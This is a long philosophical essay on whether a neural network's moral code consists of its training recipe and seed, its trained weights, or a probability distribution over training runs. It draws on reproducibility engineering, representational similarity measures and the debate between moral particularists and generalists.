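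Changing one bit did not alter any predictions in linear models, which have no hidden layer. The instability appeared as soon as the researchers added one hidden layer. The two-weight moral network is linear, so changing its first weight from 0.3 to the next representable number would leave the score for a harmless broken promise at almost exactly 0.4. In deeper networks, each training step depends on the results of earlier steps, and a tiny difference can grow.

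In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when this happens by copying a network partway through training, disturbing one copy slightly and then training both in exactly the same way. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions, but later in training it did not. Networks that already had extensive training on other data were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although additional pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. A team that builds its moral classifier by adjusting an existing model may therefore find that the seed for this last stage has less influence. The seeds used to train the existing model also belong in the full description.

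### Verdicts that nobody can foresee

Someone who has the recipe and the seed has, in one sense, everything needed to determine the code's verdicts, but may be unable in practice to work out the verdict on a given case without running the training. Finzi and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short, and by the usual measures, the trained program contains hardly any more information than they do. But no one could have worked out its strategies just by reading the rules. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the usual measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and they propose a measure that accounts for the observer's limits.

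Zwirn and Delahaye discuss Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). The depth of a string is, roughly, the time a computer needs to generate it from its shortest description. A million zeros have a short description and are shallow, because a computer can print them at once. Trained weights may be deep. Training Open-1B took 27.8 days on 48 processors, and nobody knows a much quicker way to get from its seed, 42, to the finished weights.

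Anyone who knows the seed can easily compute the generator's output, so the generator isn't the source of the difficulty. The difficulty also doesn't arise in the two-weight network, where *a* − *b* never changes, so one subtraction on the starting weights gives the verdict. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for large networks or proved that none exists.

To the charge that the code has no content before training, a defender of the view can fairly reply that instructions may settle a question long before anyone knows the answer. The rules of checkers always implied that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, although Jonathan Schaeffer's team did not compute this until 2007. The reply is less help to a person who wants to know today whether she may break a promise, because she has to wait for someone to train the network before she can ask it.

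### The same seed on different machines

The argument so far depends on the recipe and the seed producing the same weights every time. On ordinary hardware they often don't, mainly because computers round numbers.

A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it still has 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones, and training involves enormous numbers of long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum into parts, works on thousands of them at once and combines the results in an order that depends on its design. For some operations, the order depends on which part finishes first, so it can change between two runs on the same machine.

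Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, describe further causes. Splitting a model across four processors instead of two divides the sums differently, and the software may time several methods for the same operation to choose between them. The problem is worse with the very low-precision numbers that make training cheaper. When Rhyner and colleagues moved a language model from two processors to four, 18 times as many output tokens changed in a 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one.

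Even the random numbers can differ. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed produces three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple one, because each platform has its own generator. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), the guidance for one of the most widely used training libraries, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, and its developers kept that warning when they updated the page in May 2026.

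Summers and Dinneen found that training does not smooth out these differences. When they held the seeds fixed and varied only the processor's low-level operations, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% of the test images, about as many as when they changed the initial weights. If a moral classifier behaves the same way, "the recipe with seed 42" may produce a classifier that labels a harmless broken promise permissible when trained on one company's chips and wrong when trained on another's.

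The defender can add the hardware, the software versions and the number of processors to the code. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends that a record of training cover most of these, along with the dataset, scripts and seeds. But the code would then include many things that have nothing to do with morality. A team that replaced its graphics chips but kept the same data and seed would have to say it had adopted a new moral code.

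### Training that repeats exactly

Recent engineering work gives the defender a better answer, which is to make the result independent of the machine. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues used a library that performs every sum in one fixed order and handles other details of rounding identically on all supported hardware. They replaced the usual random number generators with one that computes each number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers don't depend on how many processors share the work. The order of the training data also stays the same regardless of the cluster's size.

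As a result, anyone can rerun a single step of the training on a home computer and compare it, bit for bit, with the published record. Checking the whole run on one such machine isn't feasible, so Gensyn proposes that many people each check a few steps. Exactness made training about five times slower than with standard optimized software, and it limited the company to a tenth as much training data as the makers of a comparable model had used.

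CertiSum instead relies on the fact that the order of addition makes no difference if a computer never rounds the intermediate results of a sum. Rhyner and colleagues found that the processor's ordinary precision was enough to avoid this rounding in 99.2% of the outputs they examined. Their software tries to prove with little computation that a result is exact, and recomputes the result if it can't. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical weights. With larger inputs, the method made training steps 12% to 61% slower than the same low-precision training without the guarantee. Two hundred steps is a short run (Open-1B took almost 81,000), but exact repetition across manufacturers no longer has to make training take several times as long.

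Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, because the model generates answers during training and learns from them. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives settings for repeating such runs bit for bit. These settings make deterministic both the software that generates the answers and the software that updates the weights. This matters for recipes like Anthropic's, in which models produce much of the training material.

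Other researchers want outsiders to be able to check a run without repeating all of it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands to replay part of the training, a method they tested on language models of up to 2 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs that can keep the data private while the developer publishes a seed and fingerprints of the starting weights and dataset. *OVIG* (2026) reports that such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that records of this kind could in principle show that a developer trained a model in a particular way to follow a given constitution, though nobody has worked out how to do this in practice.

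All this supports the technical half of the view. A developer who accepts the drawbacks can publish a recipe and a seed that fix one set of weights, and other people can confirm that they do.

### Whether an arbitrary number can settle a moral question

Suppose the person who broke a harmless promise asks why the network condemned her. The full explanation is that seed 42 set the first weight a little above the second and training preserved the difference. She could check every step of this and still have no reason to think she did anything wrong. With seed 43, the network might not have condemned her. As Bethard observes in *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), there is no intuitive explanation for why one seed should perform better than another, let alone a moral one.

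The best reply comes from the philosophy of law. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas distinguished two ways in which human law can derive from natural law, the basic moral principles that he thought reason can grasp. Some laws are conclusions from those principles, as "do not kill" follows from "harm no one". Others settle details that the principles leave open, a process he called *determinatio*. For example, natural law holds that wrongdoers should be punished, but a lawmaker must decide the penalty, just as a builder must decide the particular shape of a house. The legal philosopher John Finnis developed the idea in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980).

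The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. Safety requires that all drivers keep to the same side, but either side would do, so a legislature could choose by tossing a coin. Once it has chosen, a driver who keeps to the other side endangers people and acts wrongly. An arbitrary detail can still create real obligations, because there is a good reason to have some settled rule.

The seed might work as a convention. There is good reason to give the same verdict to two people who each break a promise harmlessly, and fixing one seed for everybody does that. On this account, it is as mistaken to demand a moral reason for choosing 42 as the seed as it is to demand one for driving on the right.

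But the legislature knew which question it was settling, saw that either answer would do, and told drivers which one it had chosen. Aquinas thought a law must be an ordinance of reason and must be made public. A team that fixes a seed has made a number public, but it usually has no idea which moral questions it has settled by doing so. For some, either answer may be acceptable, as with the choice between two polite apologies. Others may have a right answer that the data didn't cover, and settling those by seed is more like deciding guilt by lot. *Determinatio* also has limits. A lawmaker may choose between a fine of 50 and a fine of 60, but one who took penalties from a random number generator without reading them could impose the death penalty for illegal parking.

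Lawmakers sometimes settle questions they haven't thought of. In 1926 Turkey adopted a civil code closely based on Switzerland's, and it must have decided many disputes that no Turkish legislator had considered. Still, Swiss jurists had written the rules for reasons, and a Turkish judge could look up a rule and see what it covered. A user can also put a case to a trained network, but she can't tell from its answer whether the data supported the verdict or the verdict depended on the seed.

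To find out which verdicts depend on the seed, a team has to train more networks with other seeds and compare them. Even then it will miss many disagreements. If 1% of seeds give a different verdict on some case, ten extra runs have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of revealing it, and only if someone thinks to test that case. Where the team does find disagreements, it can publish them, check that either verdict would be acceptable and adopt the one its seed gives. Those verdicts are then comparable to a rule about which side of the road to drive on. The comparison fails for the other verdicts that depend on the seed, which have no authority beyond that of the decision to use a seed at all.

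### Choosing a seed for its verdicts

A seed is arbitrary only if nobody chose it for its results, and developers often choose seeds for that reason. Bethard recommends trying several seeds and keeping the one that performs best on validation data, as with any other adjustable setting. Picard suspected in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) that computer vision researchers also select seeds unintentionally, because they keep adjusting a model until a run does well by chance.

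Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks from the same recipe, tests them on hard moral cases and keeps the one whose verdicts it likes best. Identifying one run out of 1,000 takes log₂(1000), or about 10 bits. Human judgment can therefore have added at most about 10 bits to the result through this selection, however long the team deliberated.

Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, use a similar count. They imagine drawing networks at random until one fits the training data. The seed and the number of draws then describe that network. If a fraction *p* of networks fit, the search takes 1/*p* draws on average, and with more than 99.9% probability the number of draws can be written in log₂(1/*p*) + 10 bits. The same reasoning applies to a team looking for certain verdicts. If half of all runs permit a harmless broken promise, a team that insists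 on that verdict needs two draws on average and adds one bit to the description.

Ten bits of selection, about what a team gets by choosing one run from 1,000, can have a large effect on a model's moral verdicts. If ten moral questions are each independently equally likely to come out either way, one run in 1,024 gives all ten answers the team wants, and the chance of finding at least one such run among 1,000 is about 62%. The team could instead use all ten bits on one question and obtain a verdict that only one run in a thousand gives. This selection involves far less judgment than went into a large dataset, but it may affect the very cases people most want to argue about.

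Researchers have already searched in this way for moral and legal reasons. A lender may have to show that no equally useful model would have been less discriminatory. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) simulates searches for such alternatives, with 10,000 models in each. For one type of model, the searches varied only the random seed. Choosing one of 10,000 seeds adds at most 13.3 bits. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that on many datasets retrained models varied considerably more in how unequally they treated groups than in accuracy, so a search can reduce the inequality with little loss of accuracy. A team that chooses a seed because the resulting model discriminates less has a moral reason for its choice.

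That reason covers only the cases the team examined, but the chosen network also has verdicts on countless others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that reporting the best of ten seeds raised a standard measure of accuracy by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026, without improving the models. A team that picks the seed with the highest score on a small set of moral cases may similarly have found a network that scored well by luck rather than a wiser one. This problem doesn't arise when a team picks a network because it permits a harmless broken promise, since the network will keep giving that verdict.

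Seed selection is also hard to detect. An outsider who replays Open-1B's training can confirm that seed 42 leads to the published weights, but can't tell whether anyone tried other seeds first. The choice of 42 is mild evidence that nobody did, since the number is popular with programmers and a search would rarely end there. Selection matters enough in differential privacy, which protects people's data by adding random noise during training, that *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) requires a seed picked truly at random. A team that wants to claim its moral classifier's seed was arbitrary could commit to using a number from a future public lottery.

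A team that openly selects a network can more plausibly claim to endorse the verdicts it examined, but its choice has little to do with the seed, because it compared the networks by their answers. It could have done so without knowing any of the seeds, and it could now delete the chosen network's seed, keep the weights and get the same verdict on every case.

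## The view that the trained model is the code

If a team can delete the seed and lose nothing, perhaps the moral code is in the trained network's weights. When a person asks the network about a harmless broken promise, the verdict comes from those weights, whatever dataset, procedure and seed produced them.

A trained network also has properties that people want in a code. It is finite and exact, because its weights are a list of numbers of known length, and a team can copy it without changing a digit. It returns a verdict on every input. It can outlast its recipe, since the classifier would still work if the team lost its dataset.

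On this view, the trained network is the moral code, and the recipe and seed are part of its history. A statute may go through several drafts and compromises before a legislature passes it, but only the final text is law. A court may consult the drafts when the wording is unclear, without treating them as a second statute. An arbitrary seed is no more of a problem for the code than an arbitrary choice of wording during drafting is for a statute, because the team adopts or rejects the network for the verdicts it gives.

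Completeness is easier to achieve than it sounds, though, because a classifier with two possible outputs will return "wrong" or "permitted" even for a shopping list or a string of random letters. Its inputs are also descriptions rather than acts. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) begins with an example that shows why this matters. Someone learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she returns to her first judgment. A network might return the same three verdicts for the three descriptions, and each would be sensible, but there was only one act. To get a single verdict on it, someone has to decide how much to include in the description, and the weights don't contain a rule for that.

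The view also implies that a network can't violate its own code. From 1889 to 1960 a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre, so no measurement could have shown that the bar was the wrong length. Similarly, if the weights are the code and the network permits torturing a prisoner for fun, the code permits it. The team can still call the code bad and replace it, but can't say that the network failed to follow the code, as it could on the recipe view.

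### Weights and functions

If the weights are literally the code, there are far too many codes. Swapping hidden units within a layer changes the weights but not the function, and 10 units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. A layer of 128 units, small by current standards, has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ orderings.

Reordering isn't the only change of this kind. In many networks a hidden unit passes its total input on if the total is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Doubling every number that feeds into such a unit and halving every weight that leads out of it gives a new list of weights and the same function. Nobody would say that the team had changed its moral code by doing this, just as a statute stays the same when a printer sets it in another typeface. (On a real processor, reordering the units also changes the order of addition, so rounding could flip a case whose score is almost exactly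 zero. The functions are strictly identical only in exact arithmetic.)

So the code must be the learned function or something coarser, and there is some reason to choose the latter. The two-weight network that learned the promise function has weights of 2.3 and 1.9. If the team doubles them to 4.6 and 3.8, every score doubles but none changes sign, so every verdict stays the same. If the code only sorts acts into wrong and permitted, it hasn't changed. Someone who reads the scores as degrees of wrongness might disagree, but training often increases the scores on cases that a network already classifies correctly, even though those acts have not become any worse.

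### When two networks hold the same code

By the strictest test, two networks have the same code only if they give the same verdict on every possible case. Networks trained from different seeds would rarely pass. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, for example, disagreed on about one test image in ten.

Counting two networks as having the same code when they agree on, say, 99% of cases creates a problem, because sameness should carry over from one pair to the next. If A has the same code as B, and B has the same code as C, then A has the same code as C. But A and B may differ on 1% of cases and B and C on another 1%, so that A and C agree on only 98%. A hundred such steps could lead to a network that contradicts the first on every case.

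The percentage also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose that of every 100 cases people submit, 98 involve both a broken promise and harm or neither, one involves only a broken promise and one involves only harm. The promise function and the harm function then agree on 98%. With a tolerance of 5% they would count as the same code, although they disagree about the cases that distinguish a morality of promises from a morality of harm. If one counts each of the four combinations once, they agree on only half. A team could give more weight to important disagreements, but it would need a moral view about which ones are important before it could count its codes.

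One could also look inside the networks and compare how they reach their verdicts. This fits the idea that a code should explain its verdicts, since two networks may condemn the same act for different reasons. But it is hard to find a measure of similarity that captures such differences.

### How similar networks are inside

Many researchers use a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. They give two networks the same inputs and record how the units in some layer respond. For each network they make a table *K* with an entry for every pair of inputs, which is large when the layer responds to the two inputs in similar ways. After centering the tables, so that only differences from the average response count, they compute

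CKA = ⟨*K*₁, *K*₂⟩ / (‖*K*₁‖ ‖*K*₂‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the tables. The result is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Reordering the units doesn't change the result because the tables compare inputs, not individual units.

Networks from different seeds are usually quite similar by such measures. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that these networks represent inputs in matching ways, although the numbers differ and individual features match only partly. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the similarity extends to networks of different widths and architectures and grows with size and performance. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four language models with different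 seeds and reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in their large-scale structure. One part of that structure, which involves handling spaces, developed differently in two of the four, and the researchers do not know why.

Some of this similarity may have little to do with what the networks learned. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained networks with random weights shared structure with each other far above chance, although it differed strongly from the structure that trained networks share. Two moral classifiers might therefore look alike partly because they have the same design and receive the same sentences.

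Networks with highly similar internal responses can also behave differently. *FlowGenesis* (2026) reports CKA values between 0.870 and 0.906 for networks that learned to classify pictures of clothing from different seeds, and warns that such values don't imply identical decision boundaries. Across the four kinds of case, the two-weight network that learned the promise function scores 4.2, −4.2, 0.4 and −0.4, and the one that learned the harm function scores 4.3, −4.3, −0.7 and 0.7. Treating these scores as the networks' internal responses gives a CKA of 0.94 across all four kinds and exactly 1 on the labelled cases alone. Yet the networks give opposite verdicts on two of the four kinds.

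In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and then both received the same further training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point they still disagreed on 3.1% of the test images, and their centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between internal representations on which 1 is the maximum, averaged 0.86. In a longer experiment with five pairs, 50,000 steps of shared training did not remove the difference.

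Reversing the order of whole groups of digits is a bigger change than the shuffling a seed usually controls, so the gap between ordinary seeds could be smaller. Mutlu also found that the networks held almost the same information about the digits but arranged it differently. Simple classifiers that used only the networks' internal responses, trained on 500 labelled examples per digit, did equally well on both to within half a percentage point. Whether the different arrangement is a difference in "how they decide" depends on what the phrase means.

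Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that such choices explain why researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about the same models. One study had proposed that models converge on a common representation as they become more capable, and other researchers then narrowed or disputed the claim. The evidence for convergence was mainly that models tend to agree on nearest neighbours. If one model treats a picture of a cat as closest to a picture of a lynx, the other tends to do so too. Stretching all of one model's large distances without changing their order leaves every input with the same neighbours but can lower CKA. The method of correcting for chance also affects the result. For one family of language models, a correction turned a trend of 0.68 between size and similarity into one of −0.85.

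Shi and colleagues call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the stronger one also passes the weaker. They define *p* as the probability that a pair of runs meets a given criterion when teams train models independently, and they call agreement reliable if *p* reaches a chosen level such as 95%. A recipe could reliably produce "the same code" by a weak criterion but almost never do so by a strong one. The mathematics does not determine which criterion is right for moral codes.

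The tools for looking inside a trained model add some uncertainty. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into features they can try to interpret. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that when autoencoders were trained with different seeds, 91.8% of features had a match under the other seed with 512 features, but only 54.5% did with 32,768. A team that used this method on two moral classifiers might find differences that came from the autoencoders rather than the classifiers.

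Internal similarity is therefore a poor test, at present, of whether two networks have the same moral code. Their verdicts are easier to compare, and by the strict test two seeds will normally produce two codes. A defender of this view can accept that, provided each network contains something that deserves to be called a code and not just a collection of answers.

### The argument that there must be a pattern

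Jackson, Pettit and Smith have an argument that might provide this, which Sukristiono (2025) sets out in *Debunking Moral Generalism*. It starts from supervenience, the claim that two situations exactly alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally. If one complete non-moral description, *D*₁, fits a right act, then any act that fits *D*₁ is right. The same holds for *D*₂, *D*₃ and so on. Together, these truths form a single enormous one, that an act is right if it fits *D*₁ or *D*₂ or *D*₃ or any of the others.

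Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the descriptions on the list must have something in common, because otherwise nobody could learn what "right" means. People learn the word from a limited number of examples, yet they go on to apply it to new cases, so there must be some pattern in the examples. The pattern must be in the acts' non-moral features, since the learner still has to work out which acts are right. If people can learn a pattern, they can in principle codify it.

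McDowell's sympathizers might answer that the pattern exists but cannot be put into words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if nobody can know the pattern that determines what is right, nobody can know what is right, which few of their opponents believe. If people can know the pattern, they have concepts for it and can put at least part of what they know into words. Someone who grasps only part of the pattern could still state some true generalizations.

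A neural network seems to be a working example of this argument. Delphi learned from a finite number of judgments and gave verdicts on new cases. A network's weights could also record a pattern that nobody can express in a sentence, which is a kind of codification that Jackson, Pettit and Smith didn't need to consider. If the argument is sound and training goes well, the trained model would be a moral code in quite a strong sense.

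### Whether moral categories have a shape

The argument has critics. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known opponent of moral principles, argued in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that people can learn moral concepts from instances even if those instances lack the kind of similarity that only a believer in principles could accept. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012) defends the related idea that moral categories are "shapeless", meaning that wrong acts have no non-moral feature in common.

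Tsu discusses Wittgenstein's example of games. Tennis may resemble baseball in one way, and baseball may resemble a board game in another, without any feature that all games share. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that games still share a disjunctive feature, since each has *F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃. Tsu finds this answer too easy if the feature is merely a list. All acts of stealing and killing share the feature of being one or the other, and nobody who hoped to codify morality would be satisfied with that. People also use some words consistently for quite different things. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions.

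Tsu suggests several ways people might learn to use moral words if there is no shared feature. They may learn what typical examples are like, which would explain why people in the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments took longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. They may learn defaults, such as that birds fly, and the circumstances in which those defaults don't apply. Or, as McDowell holds, they may learn to see things as the people around them do. Tsu's example is an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Many Chinese people would recognize this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not understand why they count as filial piety.

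Some of these explanations are harder than others to reconcile with a code made of weights. A computer can store typical examples and measure how close a new case is to each, or store a list of defaults with their exceptions. Either would be a finite code even if the acts it condemned shared no single feature. McDowell's explanation is harder to reconcile with such a code, because a network doesn't share the way of life that guides people in new cases. The network might still extend the examples as people would, but his account gives no reason to expect that.

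In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen questions whether shapelessness has anything to do with morality in particular. Philosophers usually argue for it by pointing out that no non-moral description fully captures what a moral word covers. Refusing a child chocolate may be kind if her teeth are at risk, but unkind if someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, and one can go on adding such details indefinitely. Väyrynen accepts this but finds the same pattern in many non-moral words. "Horse", "red", "painful" and some of the terms biologists use for the structures of organisms are also notoriously hard to analyse in independent terms. A more general explanation is that many words have no equivalent in a vocabulary that avoids them, which is no special reason to reject moral principles.

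If Väyrynen is right, shapelessness is less of an obstacle to treating the trained model as the code than it first appears. Image classifiers learn to recognize horses although nobody can define a horse in terms of pixels. Moral words could be similarly hard to define, and a network might still learn to apply them. Väyrynen also points out that a pattern too complex for human language or thought would still be a pattern, so complexity alone doesn't make a category shapeless. A model with a few billion weights might capture such a pattern.

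### A code or a list of right answers

A network could give the right verdict on every case and still not be a code, because a list of right answers would do the same. A supervenience function is the full mapping from non-moral facts to moral verdicts, however long and unexplanatory. The enormous statement about *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ describes one. Nearly everyone in the debate about moral principles accepts that some such function exists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement on both sides that it doesn't count as a principle, because it contains much irrelevant information, is massively disjunctive and explains nothing. This is the most serious objection to treating a trained model as a moral code, since both sides accept its main premise.

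Dancy's version of the objection, which Sukristiono discusses, has three parts. A complete description of an act is so detailed that it will probably never fit another act, and the "principle" built on it would then have only one instance. The description lists every fact about the act without indicating which ones make it wrong. Nobody could learn a generalization of this size, let alone be guided by it.

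Whether the same complaints apply to a network depends partly on its size. If each case has 20 yes/no features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of case, and an arbitrary list of verdicts needs one bit for each. A network with one weight per feature and a constant, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 336 bits. It can't store an arbitrary list, so it has to cover many cases with the same few numbers. Large models can't store one either. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but even a tiny fraction of them would outnumber the 26 billion bits in Open-1B's weights. A trained network is therefore a compressed function and not a giant table, although it may have memorized some individual cases.

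Compression answers Dancy's complaint about single instances, because the network works from descriptions that leave most facts out, so the same kind of case can recur and receive the same verdict. The answer to the complaint about irrelevance is weaker. Training can reduce the influence of a feature that makes no difference to the labels, but only if the data separate it from the features that do. In the promise dataset, broken promises and harm always occur together, so training can't show whether one of them is irrelevant. A person seeking guidance can put a case to the network and get a verdict, but she won't learn what made the act wrong.

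A function can also be highly compressed and have no moral content. For example, the rule that an act is wrong if its description contains an odd number of yeses is far shorter than a table of a million verdicts. It captures a definite pattern, but no one would accept it as an explanation of why anything is wrong. Compression rules out one defect of the supervenience function, its endless disjunctions, but doesn't show that the pattern explains anything.

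The weights of a small network can sometimes be read as moral principles. For example, a weight of 2.3 on broken promises and 1.9 on harm can be read as two contributory principles, that breaking a promise counts against an act and that causing harm counts against it slightly less. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini calls a standard of limited length and complexity "surveyable", and these two qualify. But they don't justify the claim that promises matter more than harm, since the weight on promises is larger only because of the starting value the random seed gave it. It is uncertain whether anyone could find principles like these in a network with billions of weights.

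### Different patterns from different seeds

The existence of several patterns also affects the argument from learning. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that because people can go on to new cases, there must be a pattern that they have learned. Both two-weight networks can go on to new cases too, but one has learned a pattern of broken promises and the other a pattern of harm. The fact that both can do this therefore doesn't show that they have learned the same pattern.

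Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that they are talking about competent speakers, who apply moral words correctly. If a harmless broken promise really is wrong, the network that permits it hasn't learned what "wrong" means, so its pattern is irrelevant. This reply is fair, but the argument then needs a reason to think that the learner answers new cases correctly. Succeeding on the examples and answering new cases confidently is no longer enough, since both networks do that.

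The best evidence that people's verdicts follow a common pattern is probably that they often agree about new cases without consulting each other. But this agreement doesn't show where the pattern comes from. Li and colleagues' one-layer networks with weight decay also agreed on unfamiliar strings, but not because of the examples. If people agree for a comparable reason, such as a shared nature and similar upbringings, McDowell could accept that their verdicts follow a pattern but deny that it comes from the acts themselves.

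Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make a more cautious argument for patterns, which fits the evidence from networks better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that moral skill is possible only if finitely many considerations can count as reasons and finitely many factors can defeat or enable them, all in regular ways. They argue that knowing a particular act is wrong requires only a default principle, one that holds other things being equal, while practical wisdom across the full range of new circumstances requires a complete set of principles without exceptions. Some critics think this exaggerates what wise people can do, because even a wide-ranging skill may fail in utterly new circumstances.

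Li and colleagues' networks have a skill of that limited sort. Their success on familiar strings is evidence of a regularity in those strings, which the networks learned from every seed, but not that the regularity continues in one particular way beyond them.

Someone who holds that the trained model is the code can accept this result. Each network contains a finite, compressed pattern of verdicts, and different seeds lead to different codes, much as France and Japan have different civil codes. But the team that ran the recipe twice still has to answer the person who asked about the harmless broken promise. Both networks fit everything the team knows, and the fact that each contains a pattern is no reason to prefer either. The team could pick the one whose verdicts it likes, or decline to pick and report how the runs divide.

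## The view that the code is stochastic

A description of how verdicts vary across training runs could be the code. Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks from one recipe and 700 of them classify a harmless broken promise as wrong. On the stochastic view, the code assigns "wrong" a probability of about 0.7 in this case, and the team can say what its code contains without picking a network.

More exactly, let *s* be a seed drawn at random and *f*ₛ the function that training produces with it. For each case *x*, the code contains the number

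π(*x*) = P(*f*ₛ(*x*) = "wrong").

Where all the networks agree, π(*x*) is 0 or 1 and the code works like an ordinary one. Elsewhere, π(*x*) is between 0 and 1. One strange network among billions could remove a verdict from the code on the recipe view, but here it changes a probability by less than a billionth. No seed has special authority, so nobody has to justify choosing a particular one. The probabilities also record how widely the networks agree. A team that adopts a single network loses this information, because the network's answer looks the same whether 51% or 99.9% of the other runs agree with it.

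But a list of probabilities for separate cases leaves out how the verdicts are related. If the two-weight network's starting weights come from the same distribution, a harmless broken promise and harm without a broken promise each have a one-half probability of being condemned, and every run condemns exactly one of them. Drawing the two verdicts independently would condemn both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, which no network from this recipe does. The code should therefore be a distribution over whole functions from cases to verdicts, from which the probability for each case follows.

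### Probabilities in laws of nature

A comparison with physics best answers the objection that a code with probabilities in it is just unfinished. An atom of iodine-131 has a probability of one half of decaying within about eight days, and no law of physics determines when a particular atom will decay. Physicists still call this probabilistic rule a law. It holds for every iodine-131 atom, gives exact numbers, and could turn out to be false. If three quarters of a large sample had decayed after eight days, the law would be wrong.

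A stochastic code can meet the same standard. If the true probability is 0.7, the number of networks that return "wrong" in 1,000 new runs should fall between about 670 and 730, with 95% confidence. A team that got 500 would know it had misdescribed its code. Training is deterministic once the seed is set, while radioactive decay, on the usual understanding, isn't. This difference hardly matters, because coin tosses are probably deterministic too, and people can still make true and useful statements about how often coins land heads.

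The comparison with radioactive decay supports the claim that a distribution can be precise and lawlike. It gives less support to the claim that a distribution can be a *moral* code, because a moral code is meant to guide decisions and the law of decay isn't. If a person asks whether she may break her promise and the answer is "0.7", she still has to decide what to do.

She may also misread the number as a 70% chance that breaking the promise is wrong. Suppose the designers of the two-weight network draw each starting weight from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If both curves are centred on zero, half the seeds lead to the promise function. If the designers instead centre the curve for the promise weight on 0.74, the share rises to 70%, even though the dataset is the same and nobody has learned anything about promises. The number is a frequency among training runs, and treating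 it as a degree of confidence or a reason to act requires a further argument.

### Three ways for chance to enter a code

Some codes require people to hold a lottery. A hospital might have the rule "if two patients have equal claims to the last dose, toss a coin". Chance decides who gets the dose, but the rule is fixed, and everyone who reads it concludes that the doctor must toss the coin.

A code could also use a repeated draw, returning a new random verdict each time someone consults it. If two doctors ask about the same act, one may be told that it is wrong and the other that it is permitted.

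People could instead use chance once, to choose which code applies from then on. A country might draw one of two draft constitutions from a hat. The chosen constitution would then be as definite as any other, and judges would apply it without drawing again.

Using a random seed in training is like drawing a constitution from a hat. Chance affects which network results, but the finished network then answers every case, as long as it draws no further random numbers. Sampling answers from a trained language model involves a new random draw each time. Neither is much like the hospital's rule about the last dose, which itself calls for a coin toss, although a network of any kind could learn to return the verdict "toss a coin".

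### Why a trained model's answers vary

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the usual formula is

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose the only possible answers are "wrong" and "permitted", and at a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 70% and 30%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of "wrong" to 84%, and raising it to 2 lowers the share to 60%. The weights are the same throughout. So if the code consists of the probabilities with which a model answers, anyone who can change the temperature can change the code.

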